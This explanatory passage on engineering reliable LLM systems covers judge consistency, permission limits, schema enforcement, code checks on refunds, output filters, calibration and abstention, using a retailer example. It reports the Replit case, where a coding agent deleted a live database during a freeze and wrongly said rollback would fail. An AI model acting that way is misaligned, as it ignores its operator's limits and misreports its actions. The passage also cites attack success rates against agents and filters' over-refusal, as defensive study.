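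In the first attempt, the observer estimated the probability that each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was correct. When the researchers repeated a tenth of the measurements, the probabilities typically changed by less than 0.01, but the median correlation between the original and repeated rankings was 0.40, below the required 0.90. Much of this was due to the study's design, because in about 84% of the problems the four solutions were all right or all wrong, which left little to rank and let tiny changes alter the order. In an earlier version, swapping which of the letters A and B meant "correct" tended to reverse the ranking.

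In the second attempt, the researchers asked for a ranking of ten solutions. A day later, they resent 100 byte-identical requests and got the same ranking for 78, short of the 99 they had required. Every request had arrived, every reply had the right format, and nothing in the provider's metadata had changed.

Follow-up tests narrowed down why repeated rankings disagreed. Rankings from the same day agreed 80.5% of the time and rankings from different days 80.0%, so an overnight update was not the cause. Median agreement at four providers was between 74% and 88%. On a private server with kernels designed for repeatable results, 1.3% of rankings disagreed when the server was quiet and 10.8% when it was busy. Such kernels evidently don't guarantee repeatability on every system, although Thinking Machines had used them to get 1,000 identical answers.

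A ranking of ten is unusually fragile because any swap counts as a change, but first place stayed the same in 95 of the 100 replays. Pass-or-fail verdicts may well be steadier, and the retailer can check by having its judge score the same 200 outputs twice. If too many verdicts change, it can have the judge score each output five times and use the majority verdict. Zhu and Zhang's simulation suggests that combining five rankings would raise agreement between repeats to 98%. As with trials of the assistant, the team must set the number of repeats beforehand.

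### Upgrading the judge

Providers eventually retire judge models, and a newer version may grade differently under the same instructions. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested 23 models from six product lines. Each model graded how well passages answered search queries, on a scale from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared its grades with human ones. They used two fixed sets of instructions, a direct prompt and a rubric that split the judgement into separate questions.

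Newer model versions were not consistently better. On the 2019 queries, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with people from 55.8% to 35.6% under the direct prompt, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under the rubric. Random variation can't explain changes of that size. Across three runs of each Gemini Flash version, overall agreement varied by less than 0.1 points.

An average can also hide verdicts that were right before the upgrade and wrong after it. These ranged from 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash to 28.0% between the two GPT models, both under the direct prompt. The 28.0% must be a share of all verdicts, because agreement fell too far for it to be a share of the older model's correct verdicts, as the paper describes it. The GPT upgrade therefore made nearly half of the correct verdicts wrong. Even in a successful upgrade, from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite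 to 3.5, the share that went from right to wrong was 5.7%.

The rubric reduced the GPT collapse but made smaller upgrades less stable. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified the lost verdicts within its own product line, and the researchers checked 50 of its classifications. In 18% of the rubric cases, the newer model's reasoning was sound but its score contradicted it. The study covers one task and mostly small, cheap models, but a team might choose such models to score thousands of outputs.

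Suppose the retailer's new judge accepts 94% of good answers and rejects 75% of bad ones. The reported pass rate would drop from 90% to about 86%, although the assistant had not changed. To avoid being misled, the retailer should run its judge on a fixed model snapshot and keep every output that staff have labelled. Because the labels describe the answers, they remain valid when the judge changes, and the retailer can measure a new judge on the same outputs without paying for more labelling.

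### From a score to a repair

Even with an accurate score, engineers may not know what to change. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, at organisations from tiny start-ups to Fortune 500 companies. Most built products on models they accessed through an API. Seventeen had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the results-actionability gap. Informal "vibe checks" were common, and only three practitioners actively used judge models.

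Some results were too vague to act on. A tester told one team that its chatbot seemed patronising, but the cause could have been the prompt's tone, the length of the replies or the whole flow of the conversation. Precise scores could be just as unhelpful, because any of several interacting parts might have caused them. One practitioner asked, "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?" Their team had chosen groundedness, a measure of whether answers rest on the supplied documents, mainly because colleagues objected to it least.

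Van der Maden and colleagues recommend that teams decide during design how each likely failure would show up and what they could adjust, keep notes on what has worked, and change one thing at a time. One practitioner already tied every test to a written requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product had missed. The evidence for these remedies is thin because it comes from interviews, and the researchers recruited participants partly through their own professional networks.

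The stored test cases let engineers change one thing at a time. If the assistant wrongly refunds a kettle, they can replay that conversation with the correct policy page inserted by hand. If the assistant then decides correctly, the document search is probably at fault. If it still grants the refund, the engineers can restore the original page and reword the ambiguous sentence in the system prompt, then try another model. They should run each variant at least ten times.

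## Limiting what the system can do

A repair fixes a failure that somebody has already seen. Engineers can't predict what the model will do with the next strange message, so they also limit how much harm any output can cause. They set these limits in ordinary software that they can read and test, such as the cap in the refund code.

### An instruction in place of a permission

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit under a "code and action freeze", which ruled out changes to live systems. According to Lemkin's posts, reported by Fortune (2025), the agent still deleted the live database, containing data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It also replied that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data.

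The agent received the freeze only as a text instruction and still had permission to delete the data. A Replit blog post, quoted by the aggregator PulseAugur, suggests that this happened because apps had until then used a single database for both development and live customer data. The write access the agent needed for its ordinary work therefore also covered the live records.

The agent later produced an explanation that it had "panicked", but this was more output from the same black box and identified no fault that engineers could repair. Tom's Hardware reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced the company had begun to separate the two databases "to prevent this categorically".

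According to Replit's documentation, the agent currently can't modify the live database directly and reads it through a read-only copy. However, if the agent deletes a column from the development database, publishing the app deletes that column from the live one too. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so preventing this kind of loss depends on the user reading the warning.

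### Limits on access and on damage

The strongest limits remove an ability, because nobody then has to foresee how the model might misuse it. With read-only access, the retailer's assistant could look up orders and recommend refunds but not pay them, so if it misread a claim, no refund would be paid unless a member of staff agreed. On the earlier assumptions, approving every decision would take staff about 100 hours a month. The assistant could still give wrong advice or reveal something it had read.

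If the assistant has to act, the next best limit is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task requires. The retailer's software can take the customer's identity from the website login and open only that customer's orders. If someone gets the model to request a stranger's order, the software returns an error.

In a fixed workflow, the model doesn't choose the steps. *STAGE* (2026) describes a coordinating program that gives the model one bounded task at a time, validates the result and follows declared rules to choose the next step. The retailer's program could find the order, fetch the policy, ask the model to classify the complaint and then check the refund, so the model could never skip the policy. But a request to return one item, exchange another and change an address doesn't fit a single path, so the workflow needs a way to pass such requests to staff.

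A wrapper interface restricts what a model can do with a tool. For example, a payment company's API might allow refunds of any amount to any card. A retailer can wrap the API in its own function, which accepts only an order number, an item and an amount, and always refunds the original payment method. The model can't redirect a refund to a fraudster's card because the function has no field for a card.

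A sandbox is an isolated copy of a system in which an agent can act without touching live data. It suits coding agents well because engineers can test the changed code before they merge it. The retailer could use one to test how its agent issues refunds, but the test would not show whether a customer's kettle really arrived cracked.

Spending and rate limits let some bad actions succeed but cap the total. The retailer's assumed refunds come to about £2,700 a day, so it might set a daily limit of £4,000. A phrase that always produces a refund could then cost at most £8,000 over a weekend. However, once fraudsters have used up the limit, honest customers have to wait as well. A second limit on each customer's account makes it harder for fraudsters to use up the shared one.

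Finally, engineers can make actions reversible. The retailer could hold each refund overnight before paying it, much as Replit keeps a deleted live database recoverable for seven days. The delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and nobody can take back advice that a customer has already followed.

### Enforced output formats

The refund code can read only requests in the right form. A schema is a formal description of that form, including each field's name and allowed values. Many providers can enforce a schema while the model generates its answer. At each step, the software gives zero probability to every token that would break the schema and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

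Suppose a decision field may hold "refund", "refuse" or "staff". The model gives these probabilities of 60%, 12% and 8%, and spreads the other 20% over words that the schema forbids. Enforcing the schema raises the three probabilities to 75%, 15% and 10%. The chance of a refund therefore rises from 60% to 75%, whether a refund is correct or a mistake.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a general version of this:

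P(correct answer, enforced) = P(correct answer) / Z

Here Z is the product of the shares of probability that the schema permits at each step of the correct answer. Z is never more than 1, so enforcement can't make the correct answer less likely. The proof assumes that the model's earlier reasoning stays the same and that the schema permits the correct answer. A schema that offers only "refund" and "refuse" breaks the second assumption for every case that should go to staff.

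A request can match the required format exactly and still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents into a given schema. On 5,000 text passages, GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values were right, and fewer than half of its answers were right in every field. The strict scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat, since it counted "United States" as wrong where the answer key had "American".

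The same researchers tested three models with enforcement switched on, using 115 meeting transcripts. The share of valid answers rose by about ten points for two Gemini models and fell by six points for GPT-5.4. The accuracy of the values changed little, by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. Enforcement can fail completely on large schemas. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that providers' enforced modes supported only some features of the schema language, and that no model produced valid output for a financial form with 369 fields. The retailer's refund request has only three or four fields, so these modes should handle it easily.

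Requiring a model to answer in a particular format can also make it reason worse. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found lower average accuracy in all six open-weight models they tested, and traced most of the loss to the request for a format rather than its enforcement. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 had a significant effect from the request alone. Three newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format without enforcement.

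The loss seems to depend on how hard the task is for the model. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models 100 hard maths problems and a long schema in JSON, a common data format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the schema, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because its answers hit the length limit. Letting Haiku reason freely before filling in the schema recovered about 80% of the loss. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, had an even larger drop. When Fan forced it to answer with a tool call, it wrote no reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

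Nguyen and colleagues are more favourable to enforcement. Across eleven open-weight models, they report that enforcement matched or beat free generation when the prompt and the expected format were the same, and that restricting the permitted values helped most consistently. This is compatible with the other results, since both sides of the comparison included the request for a format, so it did not measure how much the request itself hurts performance. The retailer can enforce its short schema with little worry, provided the assistant is allowed to reason before it fills in the fields and nothing forces it to call the refund tool.

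### Checking a proposed refund

The schema guarantees that the refund amount is a number, but not that the retailer's rules allow it. When the model proposes a refund, code can use the retailer's records to confirm that the order belongs to the customer, that the amount is no more than the price paid less earlier refunds, and that the day's total stays within the limit.

| What the model does | What the code finds | Result |
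|---|---|---|
| Proposes a refund on a stranger's order | Order does not match the login | Blocked |
| Proposes £400 for a £40 kettle | Amount exceeds the price paid | Blocked |
| Proposes a second refund for the same kettle | Earlier refund on record | Blocked |
| Proposes a valid refund late on a busy day | Daily limit reached | Passed to staff |
| Believes a false claim that the kettle was cracked | Nothing wrong | Paid |
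| Refunds the toaster instead of the kettle, at the same price | Nothing wrong | Paid |
| Refuses a valid claim | No proposal to check | Customer loses out |

The last row is easy to forget. Code that checks actions can't detect an action the model failed to take, so the retailer has to find wrong refusals by reading conversations. The code also doesn't check the reply, so the assistant might promise a refund it didn't request. The retailer can prevent that error by having code write the confirmation message after the payment succeeds.

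The code should get its facts from company records because the model may not have them. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes well-meaning users whose agents break a rule because the relevant fact is missing from the text the model receives. At the retailer, for example, a customer's bank might already have reversed the card payment, so a refund would pay the customer twice.

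Order records can't show whether the customer agreed to a refund instead of a replacement. *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that checks with access to only the tool call, and not the conversation, can't enforce rules about process. The retailer could add a confirmation button to the website, since a click leaves a record that code can check.

Engineers also have to decide what happens when a check breaks. The checks in *Reason Less, Verify More*, by Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), let the action through to avoid blocking legitimate work. Those in *LEANGUARD*, by Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), deny it. For refunds, denial is the better choice, because otherwise a database outage would disable the rules for everyone. Sankar and colleagues also record each action before carrying it out, so that an agent can't repeat a payment whose outcome is still unknown.

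### How well exact rules work

Reddy and colleagues studied an agent on simulated airline tasks, where the tools carried out any well-formed request, even one that the written policy forbade. In 78% of the failures, the final records were wrong but no tool had reported an error. After they added four checks in code, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. Nearly all of the gain came from one check on cancellations, which was right every time it blocked something. Another check was right only 5% of the time, so a team should measure each check separately.

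The checks added little on retail tasks, where the tools already enforced their own conditions. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, nevertheless blocked many actions in the same benchmark's retail tasks. They used a language model to translate the written policy into rules once, in advance, then used ordinary code to check each action against them. The share of record changes that broke the rules fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The two results probably differ because most of the blocked actions lacked the customer's confirmation, and a tool that checks only the order's status would not detect that.

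Exact rules can still miss violations. Of the 40 that got through, 21 broke one of two clauses that the translation had left out, including one on where a refund may go. Rules can also block too much. One draft rule required customers to identify themselves before the agent did anything, which blocked the tools that identify customers, so no conversation could continue. Without automatic checks on the rules, three of the five that Yu and colleagues' system produced for retail in one trial could not have worked.

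An assistant can still fail at its tasks even when its rules are enforced perfectly. Sankar and colleagues wrote their rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that their program applies them correctly. Without the rules, five small and mid-sized models carried out at least 33 forbidden actions. With the rules, they carried out none but failed about 29% of the tasks, slightly more than before. Telling the model which rule it had broken cut the number of blocked actions from 983 to 719, so the retailer's code should give a reason when it refuses an action.

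Rules on tools also don't stop the agent from writing harmful text. In the customer service and travel tests, attacks meant to make it do so still succeeded 30.2% of the time with the rules, compared with 41.0% without them. The retailer needs separate checks on replies, such as a model-based filter.

### What teams with deployed agents do

*Measuring Agents in Production*, which Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes in detail how teams limit their agents. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, 14 in production and 6 in pilot use. They also ran an online survey, which received 306 valid responses, and analysed the 86 that described production or pilot systems. Respondents could skip questions, so some results are based on far fewer than 86 systems.

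| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| A person intervenes within about 10 steps | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| People check the outputs | 74% | 31 survey responses |
| The team uses a model without training it further | 70% | 20 interviews |
| The team has no benchmark set | 75% | 20 interviews |
| The system follows a predefined workflow | 80% | 20 interviews |

Forty-seven percent of the systems ran for fewer than five steps before a person intervened. Six of the interviewed teams limited their systems to read-only operations, three used sandboxes and one built wrapper interfaces. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but reported that the agent could get around them when tools or documents had conflicting permissions. Only one system explored freely, and it did so inside a sandbox with rigorous tests.

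The teams without a benchmark set relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons between versions. Pan and colleagues write that 74% of teams "depend primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, and 52% also chose judge models. The 74% is therefore the share of teams that use human evaluation, not the share that use it as their main method. Even if the 31 responses came from a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 86%.

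The sample was not random. Pan and colleagues started with large technology companies in their professional network and expanded from there. Company policy determined who could talk to them, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. They advertised the survey through their events, an online course and social media. The researchers advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

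The researchers conclude that practitioners achieve reliability through the design of the whole system. This is plausible and matches what the teams told them, but the study can't establish it because it covers teams that got an agent as far as a pilot, with no comparable group whose agents failed. If the failed projects had used just as many read-only tools and fixed workflows, those limits would not explain the successes. The researchers also didn't compare failure rates with and without a limit. Among 29 respondents, 38% still ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their greatest challenge.

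### The cost in usefulness

Limits can make an agent nearly useless. Sankar and colleagues tested read-only access in seven simulated businesses. It cut the success rate of direct attacks, in which the attacker writes to the agent, from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the success rate on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom business, where customers rarely needed the agent to change anything, the success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%. With read-only access, the retailer's agent could still answer questions about delivery times, but it couldn't issue refunds.

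Narrower rules usually interfere less with the system's work, but they can still block legitimate requests. In *NOMOS*, Yu and colleagues allowed a banking agent to pay only accounts that the user had named or paid before. This stopped every payment to the attacker's account. It also stopped a legitimate bill payment, because the account number appeared only in the bill.

Teams may well be tempted to relax such limits as models improve. Pan and colleagues' data end in November 2025, so they can't show how many teams have done so in 2026. Experimental evidence for relaxing the limits is mixed. In Sankar and colleagues' customer service tests, a judge model flagged rule-breaking in about 15% of conversations with the two smallest models and in 5% to 8% with the three larger ones. But among the four models of one generation, the success rate of direct attacks rose with model size, from 46.7%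 for the smallest to 74.4% for the largest, perhaps because more capable models are also better at carrying out an attacker's request.

Reddy and colleagues' checks also blocked actions by the much stronger GPT-5.2 in 43 of 250 runs, and the model's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. They call this result suggestive and did not repeat the experiment.

A better model justifies loosening only some limits. A low limit on the number of steps mainly makes up for poor planning, so the retailer can raise it when tests show that longer tasks work. The daily refund limit guards against fraud and unforeseen faults and has almost no downside while the assistant behaves well, so the retailer would gain little by removing it.

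The retailer can decide which limits to loosen by recording what each one blocks. Yu and colleagues replayed old conversations through their rules before switching them on, and found that one rule would have refused 95.9% of the relevant actions in successful conversations. Suppose the retailer's code passes every refund above £50 to staff, and they approve 97 of the last 100. The owner could reasonably raise that threshold to £70 without changing the daily limit.

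## Checking outputs while the system runs

Exact rules can't judge the wording of a reply, so the retailer needs other checks for that. These checks have to finish within seconds, before the customer sees the reply.

| Check | What it reads | When it raises an alarm | Extra cost | Available for a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | The customer's message or the reply | A score for harm or error is too high | One short model call | Yes |
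| Repeated answers or a second model | Several answers to the same question | The answers disagree | One or more full model calls | Yes |
| Confidence score | A stated probability, token probabilities or the spread of repeated answers | Confidence is too low | Between almost nothing and ten calls | Partly, because many providers withhold token probabilities |
| Internal monitor | Numbers computed inside the model | A trained detector's score is too high | Very little for a simple detector | Only if the provider runs it |

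### Filters and the base rate

Many filters are themselves language models. A filter scores how likely a message or reply is to be harmful or wrong, and code blocks or diverts anything above a threshold. If the filter processes 3,000 tokens per conversation at £1 per million tokens, checking all 50,000 conversations costs the retailer about £150 a month, though dealing with the alarms costs far more.

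Suppose the assistant handles 50,000 conversations a month and gives one important answer in each, and 1% of these answers are wrong. A filter that catches 80% of the wrong answers and flags 2% of the correct ones would raise 1,390 alarms a month, 400 of them real and 990 false. It would also miss 100 wrong answers. Reviewing each alarm for two minutes would take staff about 46 hours a month. If the software blocked every flagged answer instead, 990 customers would not receive a correct answer.

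The share of alarms that are real depends on the share of answers that are wrong (b, the base rate), the share of wrong answers that the filter catches (s) and the share of good answers that it flags (f):

real share = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The same filter therefore gives very different results as the base rate changes.

| Answers that are wrong | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
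|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 950 | 68% |
| 1% | 400 | 990 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 40 | 999 | 4% |

As the assistant makes fewer errors, a larger share of the filter's alarms are false. When 1% of answers are wrong, 29% of alarms are correct. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise that share to 45%, whereas catching every wrong answer would raise it only to 34%. The retailer can also limit the filter to topics where errors are more common. If 5% of answers about gift cards are wrong, about two thirds of the alarms from a filter that checks only those answers will be correct.

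### Measured false alarms

Filters can look better in published tests than they would in a shop, because the tests contain so much harmful text. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put a filter called Jev in front of a small open-weight model. They tested it with 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 safe prompts chosen to reveal excessive caution, such as a question about choking an opponent in judo. In a tiered version, code let low-scoring prompts through and blocked high-scoring ones. For prompts with scores in between, Jev checked the model's reply instead.

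| Set-up | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Filter on prompts | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Tiered filter | 5.6% | 4.0% |

The tiered version let through the question "What is suicide?", which the plain filter had blocked. Its check on replies worked less well, since 6 of the 13 replies it blocked were harmless. The figures for harmful prompts are rough because the software counted any reply without a refusal phrase as an answer. A researcher read 40 such replies from the unfiltered model and found that 6 were harmless.

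Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, so about 97% of the plain filter's blocks were correct. If only 1% of the retailer's messages were harmful and the filter's error rates stayed the same, about 9% of its blocks would be correct. The real figure would probably be higher, because questions about delivery times should set off fewer alarms than questions about choking. To find out, the retailer could run the filter for a week without letting it block anything, then have staff label the alarms and a random sample of the messages that passed.

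### Filters that read retrieved documents

Text added to a question can change a filter's verdict even when that text has no bearing on whether the question is safe. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five filters on 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages found by a search. Adding the passages changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the filter. In 72% of those changes, a correct verdict became a wrong one.

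Filters that judged replies changed their verdicts in 8.4% of cases. The second most stable filter for questions was the least stable for replies. Supplying fewer passages, asking the filter to reason for longer, and warning it about the extra text all made little difference.

For a safety check, the retailer can avoid the problem by sending the filter the customer's message without the policy pages that its software adds later. A filter that judges whether a reply matches the policy has to read those pages, so the retailer should run it separately from the safety filter and test it with the pages included.

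### Repeated answers

Software can check a reply by asking the same model again and comparing the answers. This catches errors that appear in only some runs. If a customer-service assistant grants a refund in six runs out of ten and refuses it in four, the software can pass the case to staff. But if the assistant misreads a rule about gift cards every time, all ten answers will agree and the check will miss the error. This is a serious weakness because agents' failures tend to cluster on particular tasks.

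Free-text answers need an extra step because two differently worded replies can mean the same thing. A measure called semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread:

entropy = −Σ q × ln q

Here q is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning score 0, a nine-to-one split scores 0.33, and an even split between two meanings scores 0.69.

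Repeating each of the retailer's 3,000 monthly refund decisions nine more times would cost up to £540, assuming, as before, 20,000 tokens per conversation. That is affordable for refunds but rather wasteful for questions about opening hours.

### Second models and shared errors

A second model may catch errors that the first one makes consistently, provided it does not make the same ones. If each model is wrong with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong is:

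both wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two models are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.25% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong 2.6% of the time, about ten times as often. The next table applies this to 3,000 decisions to pay or refuse a refund, with an alarm whenever the models disagree.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
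|---|---|---|
| Assistant wrong, second model disagrees | 142 | 71 |
| Both wrong, so no alarm | 8 | 79 |
| Assistant right, second model disagrees | 142 | 71 |

The second model misses more than half of the assistant's mistakes when the two models' errors are correlated. It can catch slightly more when there are several possible wrong answers, because the models may both be wrong and still disagree.

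Different models often give the same wrong answer, however. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found even closer agreement on its legal benchmark, where failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

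These percentages apply only to questions that the models have already failed together, so they are not values of ρ. Both ρ and the rate of agreement matter to the retailer. If two models are both wrong on 2.6% of questions and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, about 1.6% of all answers will be wrong without raising an alarm.

Buying the second model from another company reduces shared errors only slightly. After allowing for accuracy and other differences, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when their makers and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers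 knew of no public connection between them. The retailer therefore has to measure shared errors on its own labelled cases.

Adding more models and taking a vote may not help either. On the Colombian questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to shared errors, but weaker models could also have outvoted the best one. Using disagreement between models to trigger an alarm is easier than voting, because the system only has to detect the disagreement and can leave the choice of answer to a person.

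Using the second model as a judge does not remove the problem. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given too. The retailer might get a more independent check by instead asking the second model for the exact policy sentence that permits a refund, and having code confirm that the sentence appears on the current page. This would catch an invented rule, but it could miss a real sentence that doesn't apply to the case.

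### Confidence and calibration

A model can also output an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. These estimates are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

Models tend to be overconfident, especially on hard questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, with a preregistered analysis plan. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy was 79%. But on easy science questions and reading tests, most models were underconfident.

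One of the tests asked 11 models, all now old, to predict a person's age at death from their sex and current age. The researchers compared the models' stated confidence with the true probability from official life tables, and varied the difficulty by changing how close a guess had to be. When a guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. Across all margins, the five models marketed for reasoning were close to calibrated (53.5% stated and 54.2% achieved), while the six chat models were overconfident (66.5% stated and 52.8% achieved).

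Newer models vary widely in how closely their stated confidence matches their results. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models through commercial APIs on 200 private multiple-choice questions, using the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and result, where 0 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

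The Brier score measures accuracy as well as calibration, so the comparison with the random guesser can mislead. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.24, worse than the random guesser. Flash-Lite scored above 0.25, which no perfectly calibrated model can do, so its stated confidence was miscalibrated. It also did worse than models from Google's previous generation, so a deployer shouldn't assume that a newer model in the same family will be better.

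Confidence scores can help staff choose which replies to read only if wrong answers get lower scores than right ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. An assistant that is right 95% of the time and states 95% confidence for every reply is calibrated, but staff can't use its scores to find the wrong 5%. The airline tests of agents showed that wrong answers often don't get lower scores.

### When the assistant should abstain

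A system abstains when it declines to answer or act and passes the case on. The simplest rule is to abstain when confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among the remaining answers, but it also reduces coverage, the share of cases the system handles itself.

The right threshold depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a staff check costs £1, a wrong refund costs £40 and staff always decide correctly. It is then worth passing a case to staff when the chance of an error is above 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If the model were overconfident, the retailer would pass too few cases to staff.

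*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) sets out a fuller calculation, which subtracts the costs of model calls, retries, human review and expected errors from the value of the work done. The paper doesn't test it, but the calculation avoids the mistake of judging systems by their ratio of value to cost. Suppose each correct result is worth $1. A system that handles 20% of requests at a cost of $0.01 per request delivers 20 times its cost, while one that handles 90% at $0.10 delivers only 9 times its cost. The second is still far more useful, with a net value of $0.80 per request against $0.19. The calculation leaves out harms that can't sensibly be priced and sets a maximum probability for each instead. For the retailer, a false assurance that a cracked kettle is safe is one such harm.

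A threshold chosen by eye carries no guarantee. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a way to get one:

1. Run the system on a set of past cases, record an uncertainty score for each answer and label the answer right or wrong.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the answers that it would accept and the errors among them.
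3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers.
4. Choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping that bound below the chosen limit.

Suppose the retailer wants at most 3% of accepted refund decisions to be wrong, and a threshold accepts 1,000 past decisions, 20 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, and the exact 95% upper bound is about 2.9%, so the threshold passes. The simpler Hoeffding bound adds √(ln 20 / 2,000) to the observed rate and gives 5.9%, so the threshold would fail. If the retailer tries ten thresholds, at least one is more likely to pass by chance, so it should use a 99.5% bound for each. The exact bound then rises to about 3.4%, and the threshold fails.

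Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven small open-weight models, using semantic entropy over ten answers as the uncertainty score. The results below use the exact bound and are for TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions.

| Model | Error rate when it answers everything | Share answered, 5% limit | Share answered, 10% limit | Share answered, 15% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 24% | 52% | 85% |
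| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 39% | 83% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62% | 99.9% | 100% |

Abstention therefore works best on a model that is already fairly good. For the weakest of these three models, no threshold was acceptable under the 5% limit in 34 of 100 random splits of the data. The formal proof applies to a short list of thresholds fixed in advance, with a stricter bound for each. The experiments tried every observed score as a threshold without that correction, so the proof does not cover the procedure that produced their encouragingly low error rates.

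Repeating the calibration on new samples until a threshold passes would be a mistake, because the threshold would mostly pass by luck. On a set of common-sense questions, calibration for another model, Vicuna-13B, found a threshold for the 5% limit in only 14 of 100 splits, and the error rate in those 14 averaged 5.5%. This is consistent with the guarantee, under which a trial that finds no threshold counts as a success.

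### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a related guarantee for a set of possible answers. Suppose the assistant has to sort complaints into damaged, late, wrong item or unwanted. The retailer takes 499 past complaints that staff have already sorted and scores each as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct category. It uses the 450th lowest score as its threshold. For a new complaint, the software keeps every category that scores no higher than the threshold.

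If the new complaint comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its correct category is equally likely to fall in any of 500 positions in the ranking. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 450, and so does the set of containing the correct category. The software can continue if the set contains only "damaged", and ask the customer if it also contains "wrong item".

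This works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but it requires exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases could swap places without changing the statistics. A Christmas rush with many new customers or a change to the model could break that condition.

The 90% guarantee is also an average over all complaints, so the sets could include the right category for 95% of complaints about kettles and only 60% of those about gift cards. Single-category sets can also be wrong more than 10% of the time. Suppose 80% of complaints get a single category and the rest get a larger set that always includes the right one. All the errors are then in the single-category sets, and up to one in eight of those could be wrong. If the retailer acts only on single categories, it should measure their error rate directly, as Dong and Shinnou's method does.

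Small changes in how a model runs can break the guarantee that conformal prediction provides. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, calibrated eight small models under twelve combinations of temperature and numerical precision. In one test with a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the correct answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used in calibration. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, although the questions and trained models were the same. The effect varied widely between models and datasets, and sometimes the sets contained the correct answer more often than the target required.

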